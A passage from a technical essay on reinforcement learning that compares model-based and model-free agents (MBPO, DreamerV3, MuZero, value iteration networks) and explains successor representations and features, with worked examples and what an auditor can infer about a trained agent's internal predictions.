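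An ordinary network of the same depth could do the same calculation if it learned the right weights. Tamar and colleagues tested a version whose K passes each had their own weights, so the network did not have to repeat the same step. Its success rate on 16 × 16 maps was 95.6%, against 99.3% for the original. With a fifth of the training data, the figures were 91.9% and 98.2%. The built-in repetition made planning easier to learn, but the network without it still did well. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) describes later modules of the same style that learn to find paths by reinforcement learning and can then handle much larger maps than those they trained on.

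### Training with a model and acting without one

A "model-based" label doesn't show that the trained policy uses a model either, because a policy can learn from a model and then act without it, as the Dyna agent did in the five-state environment. Among the uses for a learned model that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists, search and model predictive control, which plans a few actions ahead and re-plans after each move, take place while the agent is acting. Dyna-style updates, short rollouts and learning from imagined sequences take place during training.

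Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, use short rollouts in an algorithm called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). MBPO trains several neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward. The algorithm then repeatedly picks a state the agent has actually visited and runs the current policy from there for k steps, with one of the networks, chosen at random, supplying each next state. Soft actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm, uses these simulated transitions to update the policy. Janner and colleagues describe the original Dyna scheme as the case k = 1.

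"When to Trust Your Model" keeps its rollouts short because prediction errors add up. It derives a guarantee on how much worse a policy can do in the real environment than in the model. Taken literally, the guarantee recommends a rollout length of k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The paper considers this too pessimistic about how badly a model predicts once the policy has changed. In its measurements, this error grew more slowly when the model had trained on more data, and a guarantee based on such measurements can justify short rollouts.

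When the agent acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the policy network. After training, an engineer could delete the predictive networks without changing how the agent acts.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, which depends on its model more heavily in training and still needs part of it to act. DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that chooses actions. The actor learns from imagined 16-step sequences, which the world model generates in a compact internal format instead of as images. Hafner and colleagues tested the algorithm on more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. To their knowledge, it was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a designed sequence of easier tasks.

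In the real environment, the agent samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead". But the actor does not read the screen directly. It reads two quantities that parts of the world model compute at each step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The recurrent state h summarises the past, including the agent's last action, and the code z combines that summary with the current input x. Training pushes h to make z predictable before the agent has seen x, so h carries a prediction of what the agent is about to observe. The actor receives this prediction along with the observation. The running agent therefore needs the parts of the world model that update h and encode the input. It doesn't need the critic, the part that reconstructs images, or the parts that predict the next code, the reward and the end of the episode.

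In DreamerV2, the previous version, the world model stayed fixed while the actor learned. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) notes that the actor's and critic's gradients therefore did not affect the world model's representations. The actor had to use features that the world model had learned through prediction.

Murphy classes Dreamer as background planning, like Dyna. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) write in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that policies learned by such methods, like those learned by model-free methods, can be brittle in situations unlike those they trained on.

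### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero, an algorithm from DeepMind, uses a learned model in both training and play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that MuZero played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier program that had been given the rules.

MuZero consists of three functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second, the *dynamics function*, takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and a new hidden state. The third takes any hidden state and outputs a policy and a value. To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring actions with a high estimated value or a high probability under the network's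 policy, and adds a new position at the end. MuZero picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. It used 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

The training loss compares predictions k steps ahead with what happened or with what a search recommended:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + \ell^{v}(z_{t+k}, v^k_t) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k_t)\Big]$$

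Here u is the observed reward, z is a value target that combines later rewards with a search estimate, and π is the distribution of moves that the search produced. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5 and added a small penalty on large weights. No term compares a hidden state with the next screen or board. They write that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment, and that the agent can invent whatever internal rules lead to accurate planning. In the five-state environment, if Y's reward were 10, like X's, the model could give L and R the same hidden state, since the same rewards and values follow from both.

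He, Moerland and colleagues (2024) tested the accuracy of this model in *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* They trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the sum of discounted rewards that the model predicted with the sum that the real environment gave.

When MuZero chose the actions, its model was almost exact a few steps ahead, but its errors grew with the number of steps. He and colleagues also compared every possible sequence of four actions, or of eight in Cart Pole. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards. They also used models from different points in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole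 and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later, and He and colleagues conclude that such a model does little to help a search find those policies.

They also ran the search without the network's policy to guide it, and evaluated positions by simulated play in the model instead of with the value network. This unguided search worked well when the real environment served as the model. With MuZero's learned model, it gave some useful results in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guiding the search with the policy again helped, because it kept the search near actions for which the model was accurate. Even then, planning improved on the policy network only slightly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

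He and colleagues studied three fairly small, deterministic environments, and they don't extend their conclusions to models trained with other losses. Their results still show how much narrower a model can be than the word "model" suggests. MuZero plans with an explicit model on every move, but that model is mainly accurate about the futures its own policy would produce.

### How much the search contributes after training

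Hamrick and colleagues showed where planning affects MuZero's performance by removing the search from different parts of the algorithm on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. The table gives the median score across tasks, where 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of full MuZero.

| Variant | Search sets the learning targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in the test | Median score |
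|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No, one step of lookahead only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Data | No, one step of lookahead only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

An agent that trained with search and then chose moves straight from its policy network kept about nine tenths of the full score. In a separate test of trained agents, search added 7.4 percentage points. Search at test time helped strongly only in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, and in small-board Go. Even when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, moderate amounts of search raised the median score by only about two points.

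Planning at run time seems to matter more while an agent is still learning. He and colleagues found that search gave substantially better play than the policy network alone throughout training. They suggest that the gains in the earlier work could have been small because the policies were already close to optimal. Some of the gain in their own agents may have come from the value network, which evaluates the positions where the search ends, and not from the model.

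Schrittwieser and colleagues found something similar in Atari games. MuZero played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. They suggest that by the end of training, the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". If so, the network's weights contain some of what the planner computed during training, and the network can use it without planning.

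"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" also reports an experiment that kept most of MuZero's network but replaced its loss with a Q-learning loss, gave it a single output for Q-values, and removed the search. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, this version learned more slowly than MuZero and reached a much lower score. The suggested explanation is that search provides a better learning signal than the targets of Q-learning. Because the experiment removed search from both training and play, it could not separate the effect of the training signal from that of planning during play.

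### Four combinations

A system can be trained with or without a model, and in either case it may or may not plan at run time. This table gives one example of each combination.

| | No planning procedure built into the running agent | Planning procedure built into the running agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without a model | Q-learning with a table | Value iteration network trained with TRPO |
| Trained with a model | MBPO | MuZero |

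The columns describe what the designers built. That is enough to tell whether the Q-table plans, because it only does a lookup. It isn't enough for MBPO's policy, which is a neural network whose internal computation nobody specified. Similarly, "without lookahead" in the description of DreamerV3 means that the program doesn't roll the world model forward before acting. The phrase doesn't describe what the actor network computes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of internal planning in a Sokoban agent that had neither a model in training nor a search procedure. That agent's design puts it in the left column, although what it does fits the right one.

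### How researchers name these systems

Researchers disagree about how to classify value iteration networks. Tamar and colleagues set them apart from model-based reinforcement learning because nothing in training fits a dynamics model to data. Schrittwieser and colleagues list them under model-based reinforcement learning, as networks that learn a local model and run value iteration over it. A paper by He and colleagues uses the term "model-free planning" for architectures that look like planning with a model but train on model-free losses. Janner and colleagues say only that the computation "resembles model-based planning". They add that these methods give up the extra learning signal from predicting observations, and so may need more data than standard model-based methods.

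The researchers agree about how the network works and how it is trained, but differ over whether "model-based" should refer to the training signal or to the network's structure. Under the definition by method, TRPO is still a model-free algorithm when it trains a value iteration network, because it computes its update the same way as for any other policy. But the network contains a component designed to serve as a transition function.

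Researchers also use "implicit" and "explicit" in different ways, so those terms don't remove the confusion. Bush and colleagues name MuZero as an example of an agent with an explicit world model, referring to its separate component that a planning algorithm can call. He and colleagues describe MuZero as learning an implicit model, because that component wasn't trained to predict observations. Both descriptions are accurate. If an implicit model means information held in a network with no component built to supply it, MuZero's model counts as explicit.

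Bush and colleagues write that model-free agents by definition "lack an *explicit* world model", and the word "explicit" is important. They point out that earlier definitions of planning assumed such a model. Under those definitions, a model-free agent could not plan, whatever it computed. They therefore replace the requirement with three conditions that don't mention a model. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences by any method, and lets them influence its actions. With these conditions, experiments can test whether a model-free agent plans.

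Other papers shift in passing from describing the algorithm to describing the policy. Janner and colleagues write that model-free techniques "learn a direct mapping from states to actions", while model-based approaches build a predictive model and derive a controller from it. This is fair shorthand for an introduction, and it is true in the sense that every policy maps states to actions, including MuZero's. But "direct" suggests that nothing resembling prediction happens in between, and a value iteration network trained with TRPO is a counterexample. MBPO, the model-based algorithm that the same paper introduces, also produces a policy network that maps states to actions.

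Newer systems make the boundary harder to draw, because one network may do both jobs. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Zhu starts from the joint probability of the next action a and the next observation o′, given the history h. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting it:

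$$p(a, o' \mid h) = p(a \mid h)\,p(o' \mid h, a) = p(o' \mid h)\,p(a \mid h, o')$$

The factor p(a|h) is a policy, and p(o′|h,a) is a model of what each action leads to. In the other split, p(a|h,o′) is an inverse model, which infers the action from its result. A single network trained to predict sequences of observations and actions can learn all of these. Zhu gives language models as an example. Their training text describes both actions and their consequences, so predicting the next word can train either a policy or a model, depending on whether an action or a consequence comes next. An engineer can still say whether a particular reinforcement learning stage queried a model, but the network may have no separate component that is the policy or the model.

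### What an auditor can conclude from the label

If an auditor, meaning someone who checks a trained system for properties its designers may have missed, knows that training was model-free, they know that the algorithm left behind no explicit predictive component to query. By contrast, an auditor can give MuZero's dynamics function a sequence of actions that the agent has not taken and read off the rewards it predicts, as He and colleagues did. DreamerV3's predictions can also be turned into images. Hafner and colleagues give its world model five images and a list of actions, and it generates the next 45 frames of video.

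A deep Q-network outputs one number for the value of each action, which does not show whether that value reflects a reward soon or a larger one later. To find out whether the network represents the future in more detail, an auditor has to study its activations or test its behaviour in situations designed to reveal a prediction.

An auditor has to look at a network's architecture before concluding that it contains nothing separate to inspect. Tamar and colleagues plotted a reward map and a value map from inside a value iteration network, which a model-free algorithm can train. An auditor who relied on the label would have missed both maps.

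Having a model to inspect also helps an auditor less than one might expect. MuZero's hidden states have no fixed meaning, and its predictions are least reliable for actions the agent is unlikely to take, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to ask about. DreamerV3's video shows what the world model predicts for a given list of actions, but the actor chose its action without generating that video, so the auditor would still need evidence about the actor to explain the choice.

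## Successor representations and successor features

A Q-value combines where an action leads with how much reward is available there, and a Q-table stores neither separately. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, described a way to learn where actions lead separately from how much reward they bring. He was addressing the problem of generalisation, or how an agent should apply what it learns in one state to others. He argued that two states are alike to the extent that similar states follow them, and showed that temporal-difference learning can learn state representations that reflect this similarity.

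This description is called a *successor representation*. An agent can learn it with the same kind of update that it uses to learn values, without estimating any transition probabilities. The finished table still contains enough information to work out the transition function.

### Counting future visits

Let P be the transition matrix of a fixed policy. Its entry P(s,j) is the probability that an agent in s will be in j after one move, averaged over the actions the policy might choose. P multiplied by itself gives the probabilities after two moves, and so on. The successor representation adds up all of these matrices and discounts the later ones:

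$$M = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \cdots = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix I counts the agent's current state as a visit, so M(s,j) is the expected discounted number of visits to j by an agent that starts in s. The second equality is the matrix version of the geometric series formula.

For the policy that goes left or right from S with equal probability, and with a discount of 0.9, M is as follows.

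| Start | S | L | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entry of 0.45 for L, for example, is the 50% chance of being there after one move, multiplied by one discount of 0.9.

To turn visits into values, let r(s) be the expected reward for the next move out of s. It is 10 for L, 1 for R and zero elsewhere. The value of each state is then

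$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \cdots = M r$$

For S this gives 0.45 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 4.95, as before. *Reward Bases* points out that an agent that has stored M can recompute its values immediately after any change in the rewards. The new values are still those of the policy for which it learned M, and that policy may no longer be good.

The agent doesn't need P to learn M. From the series, M = I + γPM, which has the form of a Bellman equation. After a move from s to s′, the agent updates the whole row for s, one entry for each state j:

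$$M(s,j) \leftarrow M(s,j) + \alpha\left[\,\mathbb{1}(s=j) + \gamma M(s',j) - M(s,j)\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙(s=j) equals 1 if s is the state j and 0 otherwise. The update is the ordinary temporal-difference update for a value function, with 𝟙(s=j) in place of the reward. Each column of M is therefore the value function of a hypothetical task that gives a reward of 1 for being in one particular state. In the five-state environment, the agent learns five such value functions at once.

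To choose between actions, the agent needs a separate row for each action. Let Ψ(s,a,j) be the expected discounted number of visits to j after the agent takes action a in s, counting from the state it enters. The update becomes

$$\Psi(s,a,j) \leftarrow \Psi(s,a,j) + \alpha\left[\,\mathbb{1}(s'=j) + \gamma \Psi(s',a',j) - \Psi(s,a,j)\right]$$

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. Suppose the table starts at zero and the step size α is 1. On the first trip to the right, the agent writes a 1 for R into the row for (S,right), and then a 1 for Y into the row for R. On the second trip, it adds 0.9 for Y to the row for (S,right). Q-learning also needed two trips to learn Q(S,right).

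The agent multiplies each entry in a row by that state's weight in w, which is the reward for entering the state (10 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for the others), and adds the results. The value of going right from S is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value of going left is 9.

The agent could estimate w by averaging the rewards it receives on entering each state. That list would be a component that predicts rewards, which is half of an explicit model. But the agent can also learn the weights by temporal-difference learning. It computes the usual error δ in its predicted value and changes each weight in proportion to the corresponding entry in the row:

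$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \alpha\, \delta\, \Psi(s,a,j)$$

*A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* gives this rule for the version with one row per state. An agent that uses the rule learns every number it stores through temporal-difference updates. For this reason, *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* says that the successor representation can be learned "in a model-free manner". It also says that values can be relearned quickly after rewards change, as in model-based learning.

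### A changed reward and a changed route

When Y's reward rose from 1 to 20 and the Q-learning agent discovered this only in episodes that started in R, it kept going left from S. An agent with successor rows learns to go right. When it moves from R to Y and receives 20 instead of 1, the error is 19. The row for R has a single entry, a 1 for Y, so only the weight for Y changes. With a step size of 1, that weight becomes 20 after one episode. The value of going right from S becomes 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the agent goes right the next time it starts there. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs seven episodes that start in R before it switches, and none that start in S.

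*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes how temporal-difference learning can produce choices that look model-based if its input already encodes predictions of future states.

The successor agent does worse when the route changes. Suppose Y's reward is back to 1 and L and R swap destinations, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X. The agent again sees this only in episodes that start in L or R. It corrects the rows for those two states, but it has not been back to S, so the row for (S,left) still has 0.9 for X and the row for (S,right) still has 0.9 for Y. It calculates 9 for left and 0.9 for right and goes left, which now earns 0.9, while going right would earn 9. A model-based agent that recorded the two new moves would go right on its first return to S.

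The agent's table is now inconsistent. The row for L predicts Y, but the row for (S,left) predicts a visit to L and then X. The agent doesn't check the rows against each other when it chooses an action.

The agent corrects the old rows only when it leaves S again. With a step size of 0.1, the first trip left lowers the value of going left from 9 to 8.19. An agent that picks a random action one time in ten will switch to the right after about 22 trips left and one trip right. A Q-learning agent with the same experience would have the same values for S throughout, so the extra predictions give no advantage here.

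A change in the best policy causes a similar problem. Suppose R had a second exit, to a state Z with no reward, and the agent had learned always to take the exit to Y. If Z's reward rises to 30 and the agent discovers this from R, it learns to take the exit to Z. But the row for (S,right) still counts visits under the old policy, which never went to Z, so the value of going right stays at 0.9.

When the successor agent reaches S, it compares predicted consequences, which comes close to decision-time planning, but it looks up a stored prediction of the whole future. A planner builds its prediction from single moves, so it takes account of any move whose record has changed.

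### How people respond to the two changes

Researchers have long treated success after a change in either rewards or transitions as a sign of model-based learning, as *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes. The successor representation undermines this inference for changes in reward. In the lever test, a cached prediction that pressing leads to food would make a rat stop as promptly as a model would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the transitions as well.

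Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested how people respond to changes in rewards and in transitions. The analysis of their first experiment covered 58 participants, who each played 20 short games. In each game, a participant watched two chains of three pictures that ended in different rewards, and learned which first picture led to more. The participant then saw only the second and third pictures of each chain. In some games the two final rewards had swapped places, in others each second picture now led to the other chain's third picture, and in control games nothing had changed. Finally, the participant rated which first picture was better. Either swap reversed which answer was correct.

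People changed their preferences more after a reward swap than after a transition swap. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was a modest 0.4 or so standard deviations of the individual differences. The gap between transition swaps and control games was about 1.2 standard deviations, so participants kept most of their ability to adjust after a transition swap, a change that a pure successor learner cannot adjust to. They also took longer to answer after a transition swap.

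The second experiment addressed the possibility that people simply learn about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing a door in the first room and another in the second. Besides the reward and transition changes, the experiment included a third condition, like the one with state Z, in which participants learned only about a new reward, but that reward made a door they had previously rejected in the second room the best one. After 27 exclusions, 88 people remained. The odds that a participant switched to the better first door were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and about 1.9 times as high as in the third condition. The transition change and the third condition did not differ reliably. Slower learning about transitions would not explain the result in the third condition, since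 no transition had changed.

A pure model-based learner doesn't fit this pattern because it should handle all the changes equally well, and a pure successor learner doesn't fit it either. Momennejad and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of the two fits it well. In the first experiment, the mixture had two free parameters and only a few average scores to match, so its good fit is weak evidence for that particular mechanism. The difference between conditions is stronger evidence that people store long-range predictions of some kind. Replaying old experiences between the phases could also have corrected some of the outdated predictions, as it did for the Q-learning agent with a buffer.

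*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares the successor representation with rivals by comparing people's choices with simulations of several algorithms, including a model-based learner that updates its reward estimates three times as fast as its transition estimates.

### Getting the transition function back

The successor agent behaves as though it lacks a model when the route changes, but its table contains one in a scrambled form. Since M is the inverse of I − γP, inverting M and rearranging gives

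$$P = \frac{I - M^{-1}}{\gamma}$$

The row of M⁻¹ for S is 1 for S, −0.45 for each of L and R, and zero for X and Y. Subtracting this row from the identity matrix's row for S and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.5 for each of L and R, the transition probabilities from S under the random policy.

This matrix averages over the policy's actions, so it doesn't show which action leads to L. The state-action rows do. After action a, the agent enters a next state and the visits from there on are the ones that M counts, so Ψ_a = P_a M, where P_a is the transition matrix for action a alone. Hence

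$$P_a = \Psi_a M^{-1}$$

The row of Ψ for (S,right) is 1 for R and 0.9 for Y. Multiplying by M⁻¹ subtracts 0.9 from the entry for Y, because each visit to R adds 0.9 to that entry. Only the 1 for R remains, so going right from S leads to R. The same calculation for (S,left) gives L.

M can be computed from Ψ and the policy by averaging the rows of Ψ over the policy's actions, multiplying by γ and adding the identity matrix.

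For the agent that saw L and R swap destinations, the formula shows that the table is out of date. With the old row for (S,right) and the new rows for L and R, it gives a probability of 1 for moving to R, −0.9 for X and +0.9 for Y. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no environment could have produced these rows together. A person could use this calculation to detect the problem before the agent returned to S.

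Recovering the transition probabilities from M requires accurate entries. With a discount of 0.9, if the entries in each row of M are off by a total of 0.1, the recovered probabilities in a row can be off by a total of about 0.4. In an environment that never ends, each row of M adds up to 10, so an error of 0.1 is 1%. With a discount of 0.99, the rows add up to 100, and a 1% error in M could produce errors larger than the probabilities themselves. The agent must also have tried every action in every state, since it learns nothing about actions it never takes.

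This algorithm isn't model-free under the memory definition, because Ψ has as many entries as the transition table. Under the textbook definition it is model-free with respect to transitions, since no step estimates or uses P.

### Features in place of states

A table of future visits is out of the question when the states are camera images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace states with a vector φ of d features that describes each transition, and assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

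$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^{\top} w$$

The successor features of a state and action are the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors under a policy π, and the Q-value is their weighted sum:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\phi_1 + \gamma\phi_2 + \gamma^2\phi_3 + \cdots\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top} w$$

Here φ₁ describes the first move, φ₂ the second, and so on. Each feature acts as a reward, so any method for learning a value function can learn ψ, including a deep Q-network with d outputs per action. We can estimate w by ordinary regression of the observed rewards on the features. If φ has one entry for each possible transition, with a 1 for the transition that occurred, ψ contains the expected discounted count of every transition.

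Two features are enough for the five states if rewards occur only at X and Y. The first is 1 when the agent enters X, and the second is 1 when it enters Y. Then ψ(S,left) = (0.9, 0) and ψ(S,right) = (0, 0.9). With w = (10, 1), the values of going left and right are 9 and 0.9. If the second weight rises to 20, the value of going right becomes 18.

No choice of weights on these two features can represent a reward for entering L. The features also don't record the route. If going right from S led to R half the time and to some other state the rest of the time, and both led on to Y, ψ would be exactly the same. P could be recovered by inverting the full table, but it can't be recovered from ψ, because many transition functions are consistent with the same two columns of numbers. The same limits apply to a large network that learns successor features for images, whose outputs predict only the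 things someone chose as features.

If the best weighted sum of the features differs from the reward by at most 0.1 on each move, then with a discount of 0.9 this adds an error of at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to a policy's estimated value. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are possible even for tasks whose rewards are not a weighted sum of the features, and that the features can simply be the rewards of other tasks. Each entry of ψ is then an ordinary Q-value, the value of one task's policy under another task's reward. An agent can therefore learn successor features using only model-free value learning with several reward signals.

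### Reusing old policies

Successor features make it cheap to evaluate an old policy on a new reward, but an old policy may be a poor one for the new task. Barreto and colleagues therefore combine several. Suppose the agent has stored the successor features of policies π₁ to πₙ. Given the weights for a new task, it computes each policy's Q-values and, in each state, takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

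$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

*Generalised policy improvement* chooses, in each state, the action with the highest Q-value under any stored policy. The resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy in every state. If the Q-values are off by up to ε, it can be worse than the best stored policy by up to 2ε/(1−γ), which is 20ε with a discount of 0.9.

The new policy can be better than all the stored ones. For example, suppose a corridor has food two steps to the left of the agent and water three steps to the right. One stored policy fetches the food and stays there, and the other does the same with the water. A new task gives a reward of 1 for each. At the start, the food policy is worth 0.9 and the water policy 0.81, so the agent goes left. Once it has the food, the food policy is worth nothing and the water policy, now five steps from its goal, is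 worth 0.66, so the agent turns round and fetches the water. Its total is about 1.43, although neither stored policy would have collected both.

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one for the new task, whose weights are w:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

The stored policies are optimal for weights w₁ to wₙ, and φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. The bound is small if the agent has already solved a very similar task and loose otherwise. When the second weight in the five-state environment rises from 1 to 20, the distance is 19 and the bound is 380, while the highest value at S is 18.

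Barreto and colleagues tested successor features with generalised policy improvement in a continuous space with four rooms, where the agent had to pick up good objects, avoid bad ones and reach a goal. The rewards for the three classes of object changed every 20,000 moves, for 250 tasks in a row. A transfer method that sometimes follows old policies earned roughly twice the average return of Q-learning, and their method earned more than twice the return of that transfer method. One version had features that predicted the rewards exactly. Others learned features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks, and they seemed to reach good performance sooner, even though they earned nothing during those tasks. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active over more of the space and so gave the agent a denser signal to learn from.

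Their second test used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. The learning algorithm was a deep Q-network with successor features as outputs. As the agent trained on one target, its performance also improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on. But the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the network was learning through model-free updates to predict how close the arm would come to the eight test targets before it was rewarded for reaching them.

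In both tests, the dynamics stayed the same and only the rewards changed. That is the case in which the five-state agent also succeeded.

### One network for every reward

With generalised policy improvement, the agent still depends on a stock of policies that someone chose to train. *Forward-backward representations*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, are an attempt to learn good policies for all rewards together. They factorise a matrix of future visits into two learned functions, each with a d-dimensional output:

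$$\Psi^{\pi_z}(s,a,j) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(j), \qquad \pi_z(s) \in \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top} z$$

The vector z describes a task. Training uses transitions without rewards and a temporal-difference loss on the predicted visits. When someone later specifies a reward r(j) for entering each state j, the agent computes z = Σ_j B(j)r(j) and follows π_z. Then F(s,a,z)ᵀz = Σ_j Ψ(s,a,j)r(j), which is the Q-value of that policy.

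If d equals the number of states, B can give each state its own coordinate, and z is then the list of rewards. With a smaller d, the agent loses some distinctions between states, and it treats rewards that differ only in those distinctions as the same task. In continuous environments, the discounted visits form a *successor measure*, which assigns an amount to each region of states rather than to each state. In work published in 2025, researchers at Meta used forward-backward representations to control a simulated humanoid, which could follow motions, reach poses and pursue new rewards without further training.

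### When successor features amount to a model

Some successor features let an agent predict rewards for any sequence of actions, which is what people usually expect of a model. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is possible. They distinguish *value-predictive* state representations, which retain enough information to compute the values of a particular policy, from *reward-predictive* ones, which retain enough to compute the expected reward at each step of any action sequence. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 9 on the next move and one that gives 10 on the move after it are both worth 9. A value-predictive representation may merge these states, but a reward-predictive one must keep them distinct because their rewards differ at each step.

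To predict a sequence of rewards, they use a linear model with a matrix T_a and a reward vector w_a for each action. Starting from the features φ of the current state, the agent multiplies by one matrix per action and finally by a reward vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_t] \approx \phi_s^{\top} T_{a_1} \cdots T_{a_{t-1}} w_{a_t}$$

Their successor version has a matrix F_a in place of T_a, which predicts the successor features of φ itself from φ. If the predictions are for a policy that picks actions at random, and F̄ is the average of the matrices F_a, the two kinds of matrix determine each other:

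$$F_a = I + \gamma T_a \bar{F}, \qquad T_a = \frac{(F_a - I)\,\bar{F}^{-1}}{\gamma}$$

This is the same recovery of P_a, applied to features. The extra identity matrix appears because Lehnert and Littman count the starting state as a visit.

The equivalence requires that a linear map can predict the successor features from φ. The two features for entering X and Y fail this condition. Treated as features of states, both are zero in S, L and R, so any linear map predicts successor features of zero for S, but the successor features of S are not zero. Lehnert and Littman note that earlier work on successor features, including that of Barreto and colleagues, did not impose the condition, and they class those successor features as value-predictive.

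If φ assigns every state to one of n groups and meets the conditions on rewards and successor features exactly, the states in a group have the same expected rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each other group. Checking this for one policy that depends only on the groups establishes it for all such policies. If φ can be any vector of real numbers, the representation still predicts expected rewards for every action sequence, but it may merge a state that always leads to rewards of 0.5 with one that leads to rewards of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Small errors in one-step predictions add up, and the bound on the total error grows in proportion to the sequence length if the matrices don't stretch the features but can grow exponentially if they do.

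Lehnert and Littman also show that learning successor features can be equivalent to plain value learning. Suppose the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features, with weights w, and a linear successor-feature learner and a linear value learner train on the same experience. If both start from matching estimates and use the same rule for the next action, they predict identical values after every step. Multiplying the successor update by w turns the features into the reward and the successor features into values, which gives the ordinary temporal-difference update. The successor learner has an advantage only when w changes, because it can apply the new weights to feature predictions that the value learner doesn't store.

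Their experiments tested whether 50-dimensional representations learned on one task in a 100-cell grid would help on a second task with different goals and barriers. With the reward-predictive representation, the agent often found a near-optimal policy (at most 22 steps) from less data than a model-based agent with a full table needed. With the value-predictive representation, it almost always failed, and every failed attempt ran to the limit of 5,000 steps.

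The other test used a lock with three dials of five digits each, or 125 states. During training, the right dial spun at random, so a reward-predictive representation could ignore it and keep only 25 states. When the winning combination changed and the left dial turned the other way, Q-learning with this representation learned almost as fast as it did with a hand-written rule for ignoring the right dial. In another lock, the middle dial spun at random and the right dial mattered. There, Q-learning was slower with the same representation than with none, because the representation left out the right dial's position.

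## Training losses that predict the future

Engineers can also deliberately train a network to make predictions. They add an *auxiliary loss*, an extra objective minimised together with the reinforcement learning loss, such as the error in predicting the next observation. Many agents trained this way are still called "model-free".

### How a prediction changes the features a policy reads

A deep network for control usually has an *encoder*, a stack of layers that turns an input x into a list of numbers z, the features. A *head* is a smaller set of layers that turns z into action probabilities or Q-values. An auxiliary loss adds another head, which reads the same z and outputs a prediction. If ω stands for the encoder's weights, then

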